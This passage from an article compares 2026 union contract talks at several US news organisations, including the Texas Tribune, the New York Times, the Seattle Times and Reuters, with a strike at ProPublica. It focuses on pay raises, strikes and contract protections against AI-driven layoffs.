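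The evidence from McClatchy's papers in Idaho and Washington State is better because the company's earlier pay offer is public. Before staff there walked out for a day on May 26, McClatchy had offered a 3% signing bonus and a one-year raise of 2%. The contract they ratified in July improved on that offer, strengthened their just-cause protections, and set aside at least $7,500 a year for training in Washington. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) reported that, according to a union officer in Idaho, a higher minimum salary was the only demand the company did not meet. But the contract did not prevent the layoffs that September.

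At the Skagit papers, staff struck for three days at the end of July and were ready to strike again indefinitely. They reached a deal in the next month or so, after ten months of talks. In both places the employer settled fairly soon after a short strike, as ProPublica did, which makes it more likely that the ProPublica strike helped. But unions tend to strike when they think a deal is within reach, so some of these employers might have settled without a strike.

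### How the Texas Tribune's staff did

The Texas Tribune and its union agreed to a first contract in May 2026, after two years of talks. The union is also wall-to-wall, with more than 50 members, including reporters, engineers and accountants. They got more protection from AI than ProPublica's staff did, but smaller raises.

The Tribune promised not to lay off journalists in order to replace their news-gathering and reporting with AI. Non-journalists get eight extra weeks' severance if it lays them off "solely for the purpose of implementing AI", according to The NewsGuild's *Texas Tribune Guild members secure raises, AI protections and guaranteed benefits*. The contract also has the seniority rule that ProPublica's union wanted, under which the newest staff lose their jobs first. Most members get a 3% raise in 2026, and everyone gets at least 1% in each of the next two years. A member who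 gets only these raises will earn about 5% more by 2028.

The ProPublica Guild may have given up a ban in exchange for larger raises, but ProPublica has far more money than the Tribune and could have afforded larger raises anyway.

The Tribune's ban would also be less useful than it sounds. It protects reporting, which AI is poorly suited to take over, and leaves accountants and engineers with only eight weeks' pay, about $9,500 at the Tribune's minimum salary of $62,000. The word "solely" weakens even that promise, as it does the ban at New York magazine. Still, the Tribune's deal shows that a nonprofit newsroom could accept some limit on AI layoffs for three years, which ProPublica's management had said it could not responsibly promise.

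### The New York Times

The Times Guild, which represents about 1,500 staff, has been bargaining over many of the same issues. Its last contract expired on February 28, 2026. In March, hundreds of members emailed managers about five priorities, including AI, according to The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*.

The union wants human oversight of any use of AI, clearer disclosure to readers, and a share of the money the Times earns by licensing its journalism. It also wants reporters to be able to take their names off stories if someone used AI without their knowledge. Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* also reports a demand for protection from AI in performance reviews. None of these demands would stop the Times from laying people off because of AI.

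The Times stopped working with a freelancer who had used AI to help write a book review, which turned out to contain phrases from a review in The Guardian. The incident strengthened the union's case that the paper's AI rules were too vague. In a letter to management about the incident, sent the day before the ProPublica strike, the union complained that staff were told to use AI "ethically" with little guidance on what that meant.

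Management offered to promise that its use of AI would be "informed by" its existing guidelines, with room to change as the technology developed. This would commit it to little, since a company can consider a guideline and still depart from it. Its promise about digital replicas was firmer. On April 27, management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including the one on human oversight.

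Jim Luttrell, who chairs the Times Guild, told Flood (2026, *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*) that staff regarded AI as "a threat to our jobs". He said management agreed with the union about what the protections should be but did not want them in a contract. Olalde said almost exactly the same about ProPublica. A Times spokesperson complained that the union had not responded to the company's wage proposals for 225 days.

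The talks were still under way on September 17, when the Times held a party for its 175th anniversary. Union members handed fliers to arriving guests while a truck with a digital billboard displayed messages about the contract (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala Over AI, Health Care*). The two sides seem not to have settled by early December.

The paper's technology staff have a separate union, the Times Tech Guild, whose contract is still in force. On May 21, the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge on their behalf, accusing the Times of using AI to monitor their performance in breach of the contract and without notifying the union. Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's committee on generative AI, said the monitoring gave a skewed picture of people's work and compared it to "setting an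 arbitrary story quota for journalists". The Times disputed the union's description and said it would respond through the normal contractual process. The outcome does not seem to be public.

This dispute is about surveillance and information, and winning it would not protect anyone from an AI layoff. It still matters to ProPublica's staff, because the Tech Guild's contract already provided for a committee to discuss generative AI, yet the union says the company refused to disclose how it was using the technology. If that is right, a committee may be of little use unless the contract also requires managers to give it information.

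### The Seattle Times

The Seattle Times union asked for the same protection from AI layoffs as the ProPublica Guild did. Its contract covers 170 newsroom staff and employees in marketing, circulation and operations. In May 2026 the union announced that management had rejected its proposals on AI layoffs and had argued that "journalism doesn't mean journalists", according to The STAND's *Seattle Times* (2026), a report from the labor movement's side. Without the rest of the conversation, it is hard to know what management meant.

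Pay was at least as large a problem. The median salary in the unit was $77,000, and one in three members had taken on other work to make ends meet, according to The STAND's *Seattle Times Union files ULP over bad-faith bargaining* (2026). The union filed the unfair labor practice charge in June because the company would not make a wage offer until they had settled every other economic issue. The company then filed a charge against the union.

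On September 30, around 60 people, most of them union members, picketed near the newspaper's office. *Seattle Times Journalists Picket Newsroom Over Low Pay* (Pauli, 2026) described it as the newspaper's first big labor action in decades. By then the company had offered a raise that the union valued at $48 per paycheck before taxes, or less than 2% for most people.

The company's promise not to use AI to write stories or interview people does not mention layoffs, but it still gives reporters a good deal of indirect protection because the paper could not replace them with AI. Alexandra Yoon-Hendricks, a reporter who spoke at the picket, said that copy editors, page designers and others in the newsroom also "deserve job security against machines", according to Seattle Gay News' *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages* (2026).

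If the company's position hasn't changed since then, the Seattle Times contract will contain a narrower promise than the one the union proposed, but one that goes further in some ways than anything ProPublica is known to have accepted. ProPublica's contract does not appear to rule out AI-written stories. It requires only that people be involved and that readers know AI was used.

### Smaller newspapers

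Some smaller newsrooms have accepted broad bans. The South Florida Sun Sentinel's journalists formed a union in July 2024 and won a two-year contract, the first in the paper's 115-year history. CWA says it guarantees that no member will lose their job due to AI. As described, that guarantee is wider than a ban on layoffs, because it would also cover someone the paper dismissed for failing to keep up with AI. The actual clause may be narrower, as it was at ABC News.

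In November, staff at the Maine Trust for Local News, which owns the Portland Press Herald and several other papers, ratified a single contract for nearly 200 people. *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it will raise every salary by at least $5,000 by the end of 2028 and that it includes just cause and "AI protections". The article does not describe those protections, which could be anything from a ban on layoffs to a requirement to give notice.

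### Reuters

The Reuters dispute moved faster than the others once the union threatened to strike. The Reuters Guild represents nearly 300 people, whose contract had expired in December 2025. On November 16, 2026, nearly 96% of them took part in a strike vote, and 94% of those voted yes. The yes votes came from about 90% of the whole unit, almost the same share as at ProPublica. An open-ended strike would have been the union's first since 1980, according to Culpepper (2026), in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*.

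On AI, the Reuters union wanted adequate human oversight of AI-generated content, a share of the profits from licensing journalists' work to AI companies, and compensation for anyone whose job AI eliminated. It accused management of refusing all three, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). Compensation is a much smaller request than a ban on AI layoffs, and it is roughly what ProPublica's management had offered its staff in the spring, which the ProPublica Guild had considered insufficient.

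The Reuters union also objected to a proposal that would let managers spend all their time reporting and writing. This could threaten jobs as much as AI does, because a company could give work to managers and need fewer union members. A ban on AI layoffs would not cover those job losses either.

Three weeks after the vote, on December 7, the two sides reached a tentative agreement and the union called off its strike threat. Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*, reported a 12% raise over three years, new standards for discretionary pay, protections for staff on visas and "new guardrails on AI". The raise averages about 3.8% a year, close to the inflation rate the union cited in November when it called management's earlier proposal a pay cut.

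Scott DiSavino, who chairs the Reuters Guild, said preparations for a strike had helped secure the deal (Roush, 2026, *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal*). Members were due to vote on it on December 8. The union gave no details of the AI guardrails when it announced the agreement. It had asked for compensation, not a ban, so the most that staff could reasonably expect on layoffs was a larger payment if they lost their jobs to AI.
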